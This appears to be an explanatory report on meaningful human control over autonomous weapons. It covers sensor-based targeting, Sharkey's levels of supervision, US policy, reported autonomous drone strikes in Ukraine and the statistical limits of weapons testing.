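# Human control of weapons that select targets by sensor: what supervision can achieve and how to check it

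## How a weapon selects a target by sensor, and what a supervisor is there to do

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Its sensors scan the surroundings, its software compares the readings with a stored description of a target, and a match sets off the attack. Warships carry guns that work this way against incoming missiles, and some small aircraft circle over a battlefield until they pick up an enemy radar and dive on it. In most cases a human operator watches the weapon and can stop it. Governments, lawyers and engineers have argued for more than a decade about when that role amounts to "meaningful human control" over an attack.

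Two organisations with similar names supply much of the technical analysis. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), based in Geneva, works to protect people in armed conflict and to promote the law that governs it. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), founded in 2009, is a far smaller, non-governmental network of specialists in robotics, ethics, law and arms control. Both want binding limits on autonomous weapons, so neither is neutral.

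The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) is based partly on a two-day meeting in Geneva in June 2018. The ICRC invited fourteen outside experts, eleven from universities, research institutes and the AI company DeepMind, and three from diplomacy and UN bodies. None came from an armed force or an arms maker. Participants drew on examples of civilian machines, such as industrial robots, aircraft autopilots and self-driving cars, because engineers have long experience of supervising them and industry standards already require human supervision and a way to switch them off. ICRC staff then added their own research and drew the conclusions, which do not necessarily reflect the participants' views. In August 2019 the ICRC submitted a summary to the UN expert group on autonomous weapons.

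Civilian experience with supervision is an imperfect guide to war, because a factory robot has no enemy. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) points out that in war, opponents hack, spoof and deceive, and weapons interact with other weapons in unforeseen ways. Supervision that fails in civilian use probably fails at least as often in combat, so civilian failures are a more reliable guide to combat than civilian successes.

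### One engagement, step by step

The 2019 report describes an autonomous system as a closed loop with three steps: sense, think and act. "Process" is a better word than "think" for most weapons. The example here is a gun that defends a ship against missiles, and its numbers are invented.

The radar detects an object 6,000 metres away and, one second later, detects it at 5,700 metres. The software calculates a speed of 300 metres per second from these positions, then extends the object's path and calculates that the object will pass within 40 metres of the ship. Under the stored rule, a target is anything flying at between 200 and 1,000 metres per second on a path that leads within 150 metres of the ship. The object meets both conditions, so the gun turns towards the point where shells and object will meet, and fires. The radar keeps tracking the object, and the system repeats these steps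 until the object is gone or no longer fits the rule.

Nothing in this loop establishes that the object is a missile. A friendly jet coming in low over the ship at 250 metres per second would meet the same two conditions. Telling them apart requires information that the radar does not provide, such as a flight plan, a radio call or the knowledge that a patrol is due back. The supervisor is there to use that information before the gun fires.

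Engineers use the term supervisory control for an arrangement in which the machine performs the task while a human watches and can instruct it, take over or stop it. The ICRC says the human needs situational awareness, meaning current knowledge of the target area and of what the machine is doing, as well as enough time to intervene and a mechanism for doing so, such as a radio link or a physical switch. An operator who knows about the returning jet can't protect it without time to act, and a switch and ten seconds are no use to an operator who doesn't know that the jet is friendly.

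### What the definition takes in

The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon depends only on the weapon's critical functions, which are selecting a target (searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking it) and attacking it. Even a crude mine that explodes under a certain weight is an autonomous weapon, but a drone that flies and navigates by itself is not if a pilot chooses what it hits. The ICRC also excludes decision-support systems, software that proposes or ranks targets for humans to approve, although human approval raises many of the same doubts. It treats "automated" and "autonomous" as the same thing because engineers have no clear technical way to distinguish them.

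The stored description is the target profile. It can consist of a shape, heat pattern, sound, weight, speed and direction, or radar signal. What most sets these weapons apart is that the profile describes a type of thing, never an individual, so the user does not choose the specific object the weapon hits. Someone who fires a cruise missile at a building has chosen that building and roughly the moment of impact, even if the flight takes an hour. Someone who launches a munition to hunt a certain kind of radar has chosen the kind of radar, the area and the period of search. Which radar it hits, where and when, depends on which enemy crew switches its set on first. The weapon can also hit a civilian object that matches the profile.

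### Three duties that stay with people

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, places three duties on those who plan, decide on or carry out an attack. Distinction requires them to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians, civilian objects, or fighters who are wounded or surrendering. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate. The duty to take precautions requires them to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. The ICRC holds that people must make these judgements themselves and be accountable for them, whatever technical tasks they give to a machine.

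A commander using an autonomous weapon has to make most of these judgements early. On the ICRC's reading, an attack begins when a human activates the weapon. The commander must therefore be satisfied at that moment that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, anywhere in the area and at any time while it is active, allowing for foreseeable changes after activation. The ICRC acknowledges that views differ on when an attack begins. If it began only when the machine picked its target, people would have to make much more of the legal judgement during the few seconds of supervision. On either view, the supervisor's power to stop the weapon allows a person to carry out the duty to cancel or suspend an attack after launch.

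### Written rules and learned ones

Selecting a target by sensor does not require advanced AI. Existing autonomous weapons generally run on simple rule-based software, much like the two-condition test above. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) summary of its own research dates the technology for acquiring targets autonomously to the 1970s, and Israel deployed the Harpy, a radar-seeking munition, in the late 1980s.

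Machine learning lets developers build a target profile from examples. An engineer can write down a speed or a radio frequency, but nobody can write rules for what a tank looks like from every angle, half hidden under a tree. So developers train a neural network, a program whose many internal settings adjust as it processes labelled examples, until it can tell tanks from other things. A cheap camera can then serve as a targeting sensor, and a profile can cover trucks, fuel tanks or people.

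Modern AI makes a weapon harder for its users to understand. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, name three problems: operators cannot easily see why the system produced a result (opacity), its performance can degrade after deployment (drift), and it can quickly become less reliable in surroundings unlike the training data (brittleness). In one of their scenarios, a targeting model trained in forests misidentifies vehicles in a desert. They argue that weapons with modern AI need their own rules, since older weapons such as the Harpy behave predictably and existing regulation already covers them.

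The ICRC does not make this distinction, and its wider definition seems the better starting point for judging supervision. A person who lays a mine knows as little about who will set it off as a person who launches a drone with a neural network knows about who it will strike. Learned software also adds uncertainty about how the machine will classify what it senses. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) cautions that the term "military AI" lumps together decision support, weapons that finish an attack alone after losing contact with an operator, weapons that are autonomous throughout, and swarms. A criticism of one does not always apply to another.

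### The weapons in use

*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) found 154 existing systems with autonomy in some aspect of targeting, a count that writers on the subject still repeat. Of these, 49 fell within the ICRC's definition, and another 50 recognised targets automatically but left the attack decision to a human. The survey did not claim to be exhaustive, and it counted types of weapon rather than how many units armies own or how often they use them. It also predates the war that has changed the field most. The table sets out the main kinds of weapon.

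| Weapon | What its sensors match | What a human does |
|---|---|---|
| Air defence in autonomous mode | Incoming missiles, rockets, mortar rounds, aircraft, drones | Activates it, watches, can stop an attack |
| Active protection system on a tank or other vehicle | Projectiles approaching the vehicle | Activates it, can suspend it |
| Radar-seeking loitering munition in autonomous mode | A stored radio-frequency signature | Chooses the signature and launches |
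| Sentry gun at a border or perimeter | People | Verifies the target and authorises fire |
| Drone with autonomous final approach | The object that the operator has marked | Chooses the target before the drone locks on |

As armies normally use them, the last two fall outside the ICRC's definition because a person still chooses or approves each target. But manufacturers have offered sentry guns with an autonomous attack mode, and the ICRC warned in 2019 that a software upgrade could be enough to make a remote-controlled weapon autonomous.

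Armed forces generally use autonomous weapons more cautiously than the technology allows. According to the ICRC, they typically use them against missiles, military radars and warships, mostly in places without civilians. Many of the systems do not move, and almost all have a supervisor who can intervene in real time. Mines are the main exception. The ICRC also says that AI in targeting, swarms, and mobile weapons that search for targets are loosening these practices.

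### Whether machines have attacked people without authorisation

In 2019 the ICRC stated that no autonomous weapon in use directly attacked human targets without human authorisation. Reports from the war in Ukraine have since cast doubt on whether this is still true.

The most direct challenge is New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), which relies on a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) identifies the source as Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer, who has some vested interest in such a story. On this account, ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar cut their communications link around mid-2024, searched for targets with onboard software and killed Russian soldiers. Kyiv has not confirmed the test and officially says it fields no such weapons.

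A Russian attack on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed three civilians, left better physical evidence. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that Ukrainian investigators found cameras and small Nvidia computers in the wreckage of the Molniya drones, but no antennas for contact with an operator. The missing antennas show that nobody was steering the drones, but not that the drones chose their targets, since a drone flying to fixed coordinates by matching stored pictures of the terrain would need no antenna either. The code is stronger evidence. According to the Ukrainian experts, it showed what kinds of target the drone had been trained to recognise. They believe that an operator sent the drone towards the petrol station and that it then selected an object there by itself, perhaps a propane tank. Until now, Meduza adds, both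 armies had used machine vision at scale only to lock on to a target that an operator had already chosen. The experts work for one side in the war, and although reporters photographed the computers in two other wrecks, the article does not show the drone that killed the three people.

*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human approving the attack. Russia may have inflicted such deaths earlier. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, concludes that Russia has "likely fielded" a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, and mentions civilian casualties from it. Gwara Media (2026) quotes an adviser to Ukraine's president as saying that V2U drones attacked petrol stations in Kharkiv in May. Ukraine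 is also testing systems that select targets independently. Meduza reports that a former defence minister spoke of trials in Crimea.

Official and press statements from August 2026 seem to contradict each other, and much of the conflict comes from how they define the weapons. Blackburn (2026), in *UN and Red Cross warn 'risks have intensified'*, reported no confirmed use of "fully autonomous weapons". The ICRC (2026) called autonomous weapons "already a reality", and its legal expert Laurent Gisel told Al-Monitor (2026) that they were "already used in the battlefield". The ICRC's definition, however, includes ship guns and mines that have been in service for decades. The ICRC is more guarded about weapons that target people. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), addressed to the states negotiating in Geneva, still uses the words "if developed" about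 them.

The 2019 sentence concerned weapons that attack human targets directly. If the Ukrainian experts are right, the drone in Zaporizhzhia selected an object and killed the people beside it, so that case does not contradict the sentence. Chasiv Yar would contradict it, but the only evidence is one man's account. Nobody has publicly proved the sentence false, but it is no longer safe to repeat. Supervision was less possible in both cases than in the usual examples, because without a radio link nobody could supervise the drones after launch. Any control came from people's choices of where to send the drones and what to prepare them to attack.

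### The assessor's questions

An assessor can use eight questions to judge whether supervision of a particular weapon amounts to control. A bad answer to an early question may determine the answer to a later one. For example, the operator of a drone with no link has no time to intervene, however well trained they are.

1. Which decision does the operator still make: choosing the target, approving the machine's choice, or only stopping it?
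2. How well can the operator foresee what the machine will do with a given input, including an image it may misread, and what will result from using it in this place at this time?
3. What limits did the commander set before launch on targets, area, duration and surroundings, whether or not a treaty yet requires them?
4. How long does the operator have between the machine's alert and the last moment at which a decision can change the outcome, and is that long enough?
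5. Given enough time, does the operator notice when the machine is wrong?
6. Does the design share weaknesses with air-defence systems that have shot down friendly or civilian aircraft?
7. Where software only proposes targets, how do the people who approve them go about it?
8. Can anyone prove afterwards that a human was in control?

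## Identify which decision the operator still makes

The assessor's first task is to find out which decision a person still makes in the last steps before a shot. A crew that picks every target and a crew that can only press a stop button can both report that a human controls their air-defence gun.

The ICRC's 2019 report divides human control of robots into three modes. Under direct control, a person operates a function continuously, on the spot or over a remote link, so the function is not autonomous. Under shared control, the person operates some functions and supervises the machine as it performs others. Engineers use shared control to combine a person's wider understanding of a situation with a machine's speed and accuracy. Under supervisory control, the person watches and steps in only when necessary.

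The modes apply to all robots, so an assessor learns little from them without knowing which functions the person still controls. A pilot who chooses targets for a self-flying drone shares control with the machine. A soldier who steers an armed robot whose gun selects its own targets also shares control, but only the pilot decides what to attack. For a weapon, the assessor should therefore name the mode for target selection and for the attack, and ignore who steers or flies it.

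### Sharkey's five levels

A finer scale covers only those two functions. In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), Noel Sharkey, then chair of ICRAC, adapted it from research on how people supervise machinery. ICRAC submitted the paper to the UN expert group on autonomous weapons.

1. A human deliberates about the target before starting any attack.
2. The program offers a list of targets, and a human chooses among them.
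3. The program picks one target, and nothing happens until a human approves it.
4. The program picks a target and attacks it unless a human vetoes the attack within a limited time.
5. The program picks the target and attacks with no human involved.

Sharkey calls level 1 the ideal, and assumes that the human knows what is happening in the target area, has time to think and can still call off the attack. Level 2 could be acceptable if the operator weighs each suggestion. But an operator who is rushed or distracted may overlook that a target is unlawful, and a ranked list tempts people to choose whatever is at the top.

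Sharkey considers the other three levels unacceptable. He objects to level 3 because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. He cites an experiment by the engineer M. L. Cummings in which operators who approved a computer's missile assignments became much less accurate when the computer was wrong.

Level 4 gives the operator a limited time to veto an attack. The deadline leaves them with fast, automatic judgement, which suppresses doubt. If they are still unsure when the time runs out, the attack goes ahead. Under the law of armed conflict, however, an attacker who is unsure whether a person is a civilian must presume that they are. Sharkey argues that a timed veto therefore undermines the legal presumptions that protect civilians. Level 5 fails because no human takes part in selecting or attacking the target.

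The paper ends with five conditions that Sharkey considers necessary for meaningful human control. A commander or operator should:

1. have full awareness of the context and situation in the target area when starting the attack;
2. be able to notice and react to anything that has changed since the planning, such as a target that is no longer lawful;
3. take an active mental part in the attack;
4. have enough time to consider what the target is, whether attacking it is necessary and appropriate, and what incidental or accidental harm might follow;
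5. have a means of suspending or aborting the attack quickly.

Read strictly, the first condition's requirement of "full" awareness would rule out much of ordinary warfare. An artillery officer who fires at a position behind a hill does not have full awareness of it, but few people would say the officer has lost control of the gun. So an assessor should probably ask whether the operator knows enough to judge this particular attack.

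### One battery at five settings

In this invented example, a missile battery defends an air base, and its radar is tracking two objects. Track A is a slow drone heading for the fuel store. Track B is flying low and fast towards the runway and does not answer the radio signal used to identify aircraft. B is a friendly jet with a broken transponder. The operator has the day's flight schedule and a telephone line to the control tower. The crew can set the same radar and launcher to any of Sharkey's levels.

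| Level | What the operator sees | What the operator does | What the operator can refuse | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both tracks, with speed, height and course | Rings the tower about B, then orders fire on A | Any attack | No shot |
| 2 | Both tracks, listed as possible targets | Chooses A, B, both or neither | Either target or both | No shot |
| 3 | A request to approve an attack on B | Approves or rejects it | B, but without being able to pick A instead | No shot |
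| 4 | B, with a ten-second countdown | Vetoes the attack or lets it run | B, for ten seconds | The battery fires at B |
| 5 | A report after the launch | Switched the battery on that morning | Nothing after switching it on | The battery fires at B |

The operator has the schedule and the telephone at every level, but they become less useful as the level rises. At level 2 the operator compares two tracks and may wonder why one of them is flying like a jet returning to base. At level 3 the operator no longer compares tracks, though there may still be time to ring the tower. At level 4 the call would probably take longer than the countdown, so the operator would have to remember the schedule and trust it over the screen.

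Doing nothing can also be dangerous. If B were a cruise missile, a slow operator at levels 1 to 3 would let it hit the base. Sharkey's argument from legal presumptions is strongest when the doubt is whether a person is a civilian, and weaker when the doubt is about an object that will strike the crew in half a minute. This is why many people who reject level 4 elsewhere accept it for air defence.

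A level describes a setting, which crews can change. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, points out that some weapons can operate fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous in the field only because of doctrine and policy. An assessor who looks only at the hardware will therefore overstate the weapon's autonomy, while one who reads only the manual may understate it. The useful questions are who may change the setting, whether a log records the change, and which setting the battery falls back to if it loses contact with the operator.

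### Whether level 3 deserves rejection

Sharkey's case against level 3 rests on how people behave, so its strength should depend on their circumstances. If the machine proposes a parked rocket launcher as a target and can keep it in view for an hour, the operator can study the images, send a second drone to look from another side, and ask a nearby unit what it sees. That operator could meet all five of Sharkey's conditions, none of which requires a human to have found the target. The conditions therefore don't justify rejecting level 3 in every case.

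It also fits badly with the verdict on level 2, where Sharkey expects automation bias too but considers time and attention a sufficient remedy. A list with one entry is effectively level 3, and it is hard to see why time and attention would stop being sufficient when the list shrinks from two entries to one.

One reasonable reply is that an operator given two candidates has to look at both to compare them, whereas a single proposal beside an "approve" button encourages the operator to approve it. A commander who notices that operators have time to spare may also fill that time with more proposals. Both points count against the way armies are likely to use level 3, but they don't apply to the patient operator with the parked launcher.

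Time alone would not be enough for that operator. If the screen showed only the machine's classification, "rocket launcher, 94 per cent", the operator could not check it even with an hour to spare. Level 3 seems defensible when the operator has both the time to check and some information that the machine did not produce. Sharkey is right to reject it when either is missing.

### Rules that depend on the mission

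ICRAC has also published a less strict view. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* (2019), Amoroso and Tamburrini abandon the search for one level of control that suits every weapon. Instead, they derive three functions of human control from the main objections to autonomous weapons. As a fail-safe, the human must prevent a malfunction from causing an attack on civilians or excessive harm. For accountability, there must be someone whom a court could hold responsible if the weapon's use breaks the law. For moral agency, a person, never a machine, must make the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property, including those of combatants.

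If-then rules connect these functions to particular weapons. The "if" part describes the weapon's mission, where it operates and how it is used. The mission includes whether the weapon defends or attacks, whether it goes after targets known in advance or any that appear, and whether there are people in or among the targets. The description of the place includes whether civilians, friendly forces or enemy autonomous machines are present, and the description of use includes any abilities that make the weapon less predictable. The "then" part states the level of control the law would require. Levels 1 and 2 are the default, and states would have to agree internationally on every exception.

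| If | Then |
|---|---|
| No agreed exception applies | Level 1 or 2 |
| Humans have already chosen known, mapped targets during planning | Level 3 may suffice, to confirm that nothing relevant has changed |
| The targets are people or crewed vehicles in a place without civilians, such as the high seas or a desert | At least level 3, so that someone can check for the wounded and the surrendering |
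| The weapon only defends, for example against incoming shells and rockets | Level 4 may suffice |
| The weapon loiters, makes learned decisions or operates in a swarm | Strong reason to require level 1 or 2 |

Amoroso and Tamburrini rule out level 5, but their examples show that a weapon's classification depends heavily on how narrowly someone has described the target. They place an operator who fires a salvo of homing missiles at one particular line of tanks at level 1, even though the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. Brimstone, a British missile, could search a "kill box" that the operator had drawn on the map and hit what it found there. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this a borderline case and would not exempt it, because the missile selects the final target. An early version of Brimstone worked only in this autonomous mode, which the rules of engagement in Afghanistan did not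 allow, and in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that let a human pick the target with a laser.

The exception for defensive weapons is the most important departure from Sharkey. It covers the American Phalanx gun, Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS, all of which shoot down incoming projectiles. Part of the disagreement comes from wording. Sharkey's level 4 gives the human "restricted time to veto", while Amoroso and Tamburrini describe a supervisor who can override the machine and abort the attack, without mentioning the time limit that was a large part of Sharkey's objection. This makes little practical difference to a system like Phalanx, because the speed of the incoming missile limits the supervisor's time under either definition.

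A harder problem is that the exception depends on the weapon's mission, and the worst errors occur when an object does not belong to that mission. The battery at the air base is purely defensive, so the rule would permit level 4, and the battery would shoot down the returning jet. Sharkey's own example of level 4 going wrong is the American Patriot air-defence system, which shot down friendly aircraft. Amoroso and Tamburrini already list friendly forces among the features of the place, but do not use them in their exception for defensive weapons. A better rule would permit level 4 if the battery only defends the base and commanders have closed the sector to friendly and civilian aircraft. With the sector open, the crew would need to approve each shot or accept in advance that they may lose a jet.

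Amoroso and Tamburrini also criticise the more permissive "wider loop" view, which the Dutch government had supported. On this view, commanders exercise meaningful control when they plan the operation, and the weapon can then act alone. That may work against a fixed radar station in a known position. It works poorly for a munition that circles for hours in search of targets, because civilians can move into the area after planning ends.

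### The American standard and the law

The United States does not use such a scale. Its policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The current public version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), calls for weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither the 2012 nor the 2023 edition makes clear what level is appropriate or who decides.

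American officials regard the vagueness as deliberate flexibility. In 2018 the United States told the UN expert group that no "fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" should apply in every context. Amoroso and Tamburrini agree, but they want states to set the level for each kind of use publicly and in advance, whereas the directive leaves it to officials who review weapons one at a time.

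The directive is more precise about which weapons need senior review. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous if it is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. That covers levels 1 and 2 and probably level 3. The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon is close to the ICRC's and includes weapons that an operator can override, so it covers levels 4 and 5. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, and so are supervised weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles and bases against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target objects and not people.

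For a battery like the one at the air base, American policy and the ICRAC rules are therefore similar, since both accept a supervised weapon that shoots at incoming projectiles. They differ at level 5, because the directive prohibits no level of autonomy, and with senior approval the Pentagon can field a weapon that searches for and attacks people without a supervisor. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as saying little about how it has applied the directive, so outsiders cannot work out what "appropriate" means from past decisions either.

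The directive's text may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. News searches up to early December 2026 found no new edition, but the Pentagon may have issued one without publishing it. The memorandum tells the Pentagon to respect the chain of command but does not contain the phrase "human judgment". It asks for AI that is "controllable", meaning that people can monitor what a system does and correct it when necessary, a requirement that a battery at level 4 could meet.

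Congress may define the standard itself. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and spells out some of what it requires. Operators must be able to supervise the weapon, intervene or end its operation, and take manual control. They must also receive adequate monitoring data, and the system must record how it selected targets. This improves on an undefined phrase, and the records would help investigators. But the requirements set no minimum time for a decision, so a weapon that gives its operator only ten seconds to veto an attack could satisfy them.

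The effect of written rules also depends on whether people follow them. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by a congressional watchdog on Pentagon AI projects, including weapons. Officials told the watchdog that the projects do not always closely follow the department's AI guidelines. Those guidelines are broader than Directive 3000.09, but the directive requires autonomous weapons that use AI to comply with the department's ethical principles for AI.

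Other Western standards also don't specify how much human involvement they require. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists the American phrase alongside Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

International humanitarian law does not set a level of intervention either. The duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution determine what people must judge before and during an attack, but they do not require that a person approve each target or that the last human decision come a certain number of seconds before impact. The ICRC insists that people make the legal judgements themselves, which is compatible with several of Sharkey's levels, provided that the people involved can really make them. An assessor therefore can't call a weapon unlawful merely because it runs at level 4. The level is evidence about whether the commander and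 operator could carry out their duties, and it matters far more in a city street than over an empty sea.

### What a label can show about a decision

A high level of control does not guarantee a good decision. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers reported movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised fire, but it went to the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded.

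No software chose that target, so judged only by who chose it, the decision belongs at level 1. It does not meet Sharkey's description of level 1, however, because Ramos did not fully know the situation and had little chance to deliberate. If an assessor has to check awareness and time before assigning the level, the number adds only a record of who chose the target to what those checks have already shown.

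That record still has some value. Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own. In Amoroso and Tamburrini's terms, human control failed as a fail-safe that day but worked for accountability. Similarly, a signature approving a machine's proposal at level 3 can identify someone to blame without showing that the person checked anything. An assessor should therefore judge the three functions separately and not treat a high level as proof that the fail-safe works.

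Ramos still argues that humans must keep the lethal decision in close ground combat, where enemies hide among civilians and intent is hard to read. One mistake by a person is not evidence that a machine would have done better. But Ramos thinks software that compared the sensor feeds and pointed out contradictions might have changed the outcome. None of the five levels on Sharkey's scale describes that arrangement, in which the human chooses the target and the machine checks for reasons not to fire. At every level, the human either acts alone or deals with a machine that proposes targets or carries out attacks.

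## Judge how predictable the machine is

An operator with ten seconds to veto an attack can recognise a mistaken attack in time only if they have some idea of what the machine will do and when it is likely to go wrong. They may lack that knowledge even if the weapon never breaks down.

### Reliable weapons with unpredictable effects

The ICRC's 2019 report separates reliability from predictability. Reliability is how consistently a weapon works as intended. Predictability is knowledge of what the weapon will do in given circumstances, and the ICRC uses the word in two senses. In the narrow sense, the user knows how the system will process a particular input, and in the broad sense, what will result from using the weapon in a particular place at a particular time.

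An anti-personnel mine can be highly reliable, because it goes off whenever enough weight presses on it. It is also predictable in the narrow sense, since anyone who knows the trigger weight knows what will set it off. But the person who buries it does not know whether a soldier or a farmer will step on it, or when. The ICRC attributes the mine's indiscriminate effects to this unpredictability in the broad sense, and those effects led to the 1997 treaty ban.

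A radar-seeking loitering munition has the same combination. It may detect the stored signal every time and never attack anything else, yet whoever launches it cannot tell which radar it will hit or whether civilians will be nearby. With both weapons, the problem is that the user lacks knowledge of the surroundings. Better engineering would not solve this, because neither weapon has a fault.

Learned software can remove narrow predictability as well, because its users have to infer from tests how it will classify a new image.

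### Knowing when to step in

To supervise a machine, a person must know enough about how it will behave to judge when and how to intervene. The ICRC calls this "predictive control". This knowledge depends on a predictable environment, which most existing autonomous weapons have because armed forces use them for narrow tasks in restricted places.

The battery at the air base shows why an operator needs to be able to predict what the machine will attack. If the battery fires at anything that meets a rule about speed and course, an operator who knows the rule and has the flight schedule can work out before the shift that a jet returning low and fast will meet it, and can watch for that jet. If a neural network classifies the tracks instead, the operator doesn't know which friendly aircraft it might mistake for a missile, and so doesn't know which ones to watch for. They can veto every attack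 that looks odd, which will let some missiles through, or wait for a clear sign of error, which may come too late.

An assessor should find out what the operator does not know, because the remedy depends on it. If the operator does not know how the software will classify an object, tests and explanations may help. If the operator does not know what will turn up in the area, the remedy is better information about the area, or limits on where and for how long the weapon searches.

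### What a test can establish

Nobody can test a weapon on every input it might receive, and according to the ICRC, testers cannot know what share of the possible outputs they have covered. Simulations let testers try more scenarios, but they still have to think of the critical ones and recreate them accurately. A test therefore gives an estimate of how the weapon will behave, and a short calculation shows how strong that estimate is.

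Suppose a weapon passes n trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Cook (2010) explains this "rule of three" in the same way in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons who might otherwise call an operation safe because nothing has gone wrong yet.

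With 95% confidence, 300 trials without a failure show that the failure rate is below about 1%, and 3,000 show that it is below about 0.1%. Even a weapon that passed all 3,000 could fail about ten times in 10,000 uses. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 0.16%. If engineers then changed the software to fix the fault, the earlier trials would not establish a bound for the new version.

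O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, also gives independent trials and a constant probability as conditions for the rule. Weapons tests easily break both. Three thousand frames from one video are closer to one trial than to 3,000, because they share the same light, dust and camera. The probability of failure also changes with the surroundings. A weapon that fails once in 10,000 attacks in clear weather and once in five in snow would have a 74% chance of passing 3,000 clear-weather trials without a failure, but the resulting bound of 0.1% would be badly wrong in snow.

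Developers can unintentionally make this worse. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a weapon that its developers train on many kinds of terrain but test only in temperate Europe. Each time they adjust the model to improve its test results, they fit it more closely to Europe, and it may get worse on the other terrain it was trained on.

The bound on the failure rate holds only when inputs arrive by chance. An enemy looks for an input that makes the weapon fail and then uses it repeatedly. Three thousand trials without a failure are no evidence of how the weapon will respond to a paint pattern that no tester tried.

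*Benchmark II* (Afina and Mannsperger, 2026), a conference summary from the UN's disarmament research institute, therefore separates three kinds of test. Reliability testing checks whether a system meets its claimed performance, robustness testing checks how it copes with inputs unlike its training data, and security testing checks how it withstands deliberate attack. The 3/n bound applies only to reliability testing. *Benchmark II* adds that a system assured for one context needs a new assurance case for another, and that an attacker may not need to make the system fail outright, because making commanders doubt its output can slow them down enough.

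Mathematical certificates avoid some of the limits of sampling. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026), supported by Australia's defence science agency, presents a method for models that process images and text together. It calculates how far a change described in words can go before the model's answer might change. But the researchers warn against treating the results as guarantees for arbitrary real-world changes or for safety-critical use.

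European and American aviation regulators require that a catastrophic failure be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the operational life of all aircraft of a type. No feasible number of failure-free test flights could prove that by the rule of three. The ICRC says that standards for weapons should be at least as stringent as civilian ones. In 2019 it noted that the methods used for autopilots did not yet extend to more complex systems such as self-driving cars.

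### Why rare targets produce mostly false alarms

A detector can pass its tests and still raise mostly false alarms. In an invented example, 10,000 vehicles pass through an area and 50 of them are military. The detector finds 95% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of the civilian ones. On average it will flag 47.5 military vehicles and 99.5 civilian ones, so about two thirds of its alarms will be false. A weapon that fired at every alarm would attack about twice as many civilian vehicles as military ones.

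The same detector does much better where targets are common:

| Military vehicles among 10,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 47.5 | 99.5 | 68% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 90 | 9% |
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 50 | 1% |

The machine is the same in every row. So even if the manufacturer reports the detector's error rates truthfully, a commander cannot predict how many alarms will be false without an estimate of the traffic.

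If the commander wants no more than 5% of alarms to be false in the area with 50 military vehicles, the detector can flag only about one civilian vehicle in 4,000. By the rule of three, showing that it meets this limit would require testing it on about 12,000 civilian vehicles typical of that area without a single false alarm.

Developers can reduce false alarms by making the detector less sensitive, but it will then miss more real targets. The ICRC reports both kinds of error in self-driving cars. Some braked for hazards that did not exist, and in 2018 one failed to identify a pedestrian, did not brake and killed her. If a human must approve each target, the operator in the example has to reject about 100 of the 147 alarms, and people also make errors when they review a machine's output.

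### Image recognition as the ICRC saw it in 2019

The ICRC objected to image recognition mainly because machines do not see as people do. Software processes a picture of a cat as a large set of numbers representing pixels. It can learn to match certain patterns in those numbers to the label "cat" without any idea of what a cat is. A program trained on pictures of cats on chairs may miss a cat on the floor, or label an empty chair a cat. People would not make such mistakes, so a supervisor would have trouble anticipating them.

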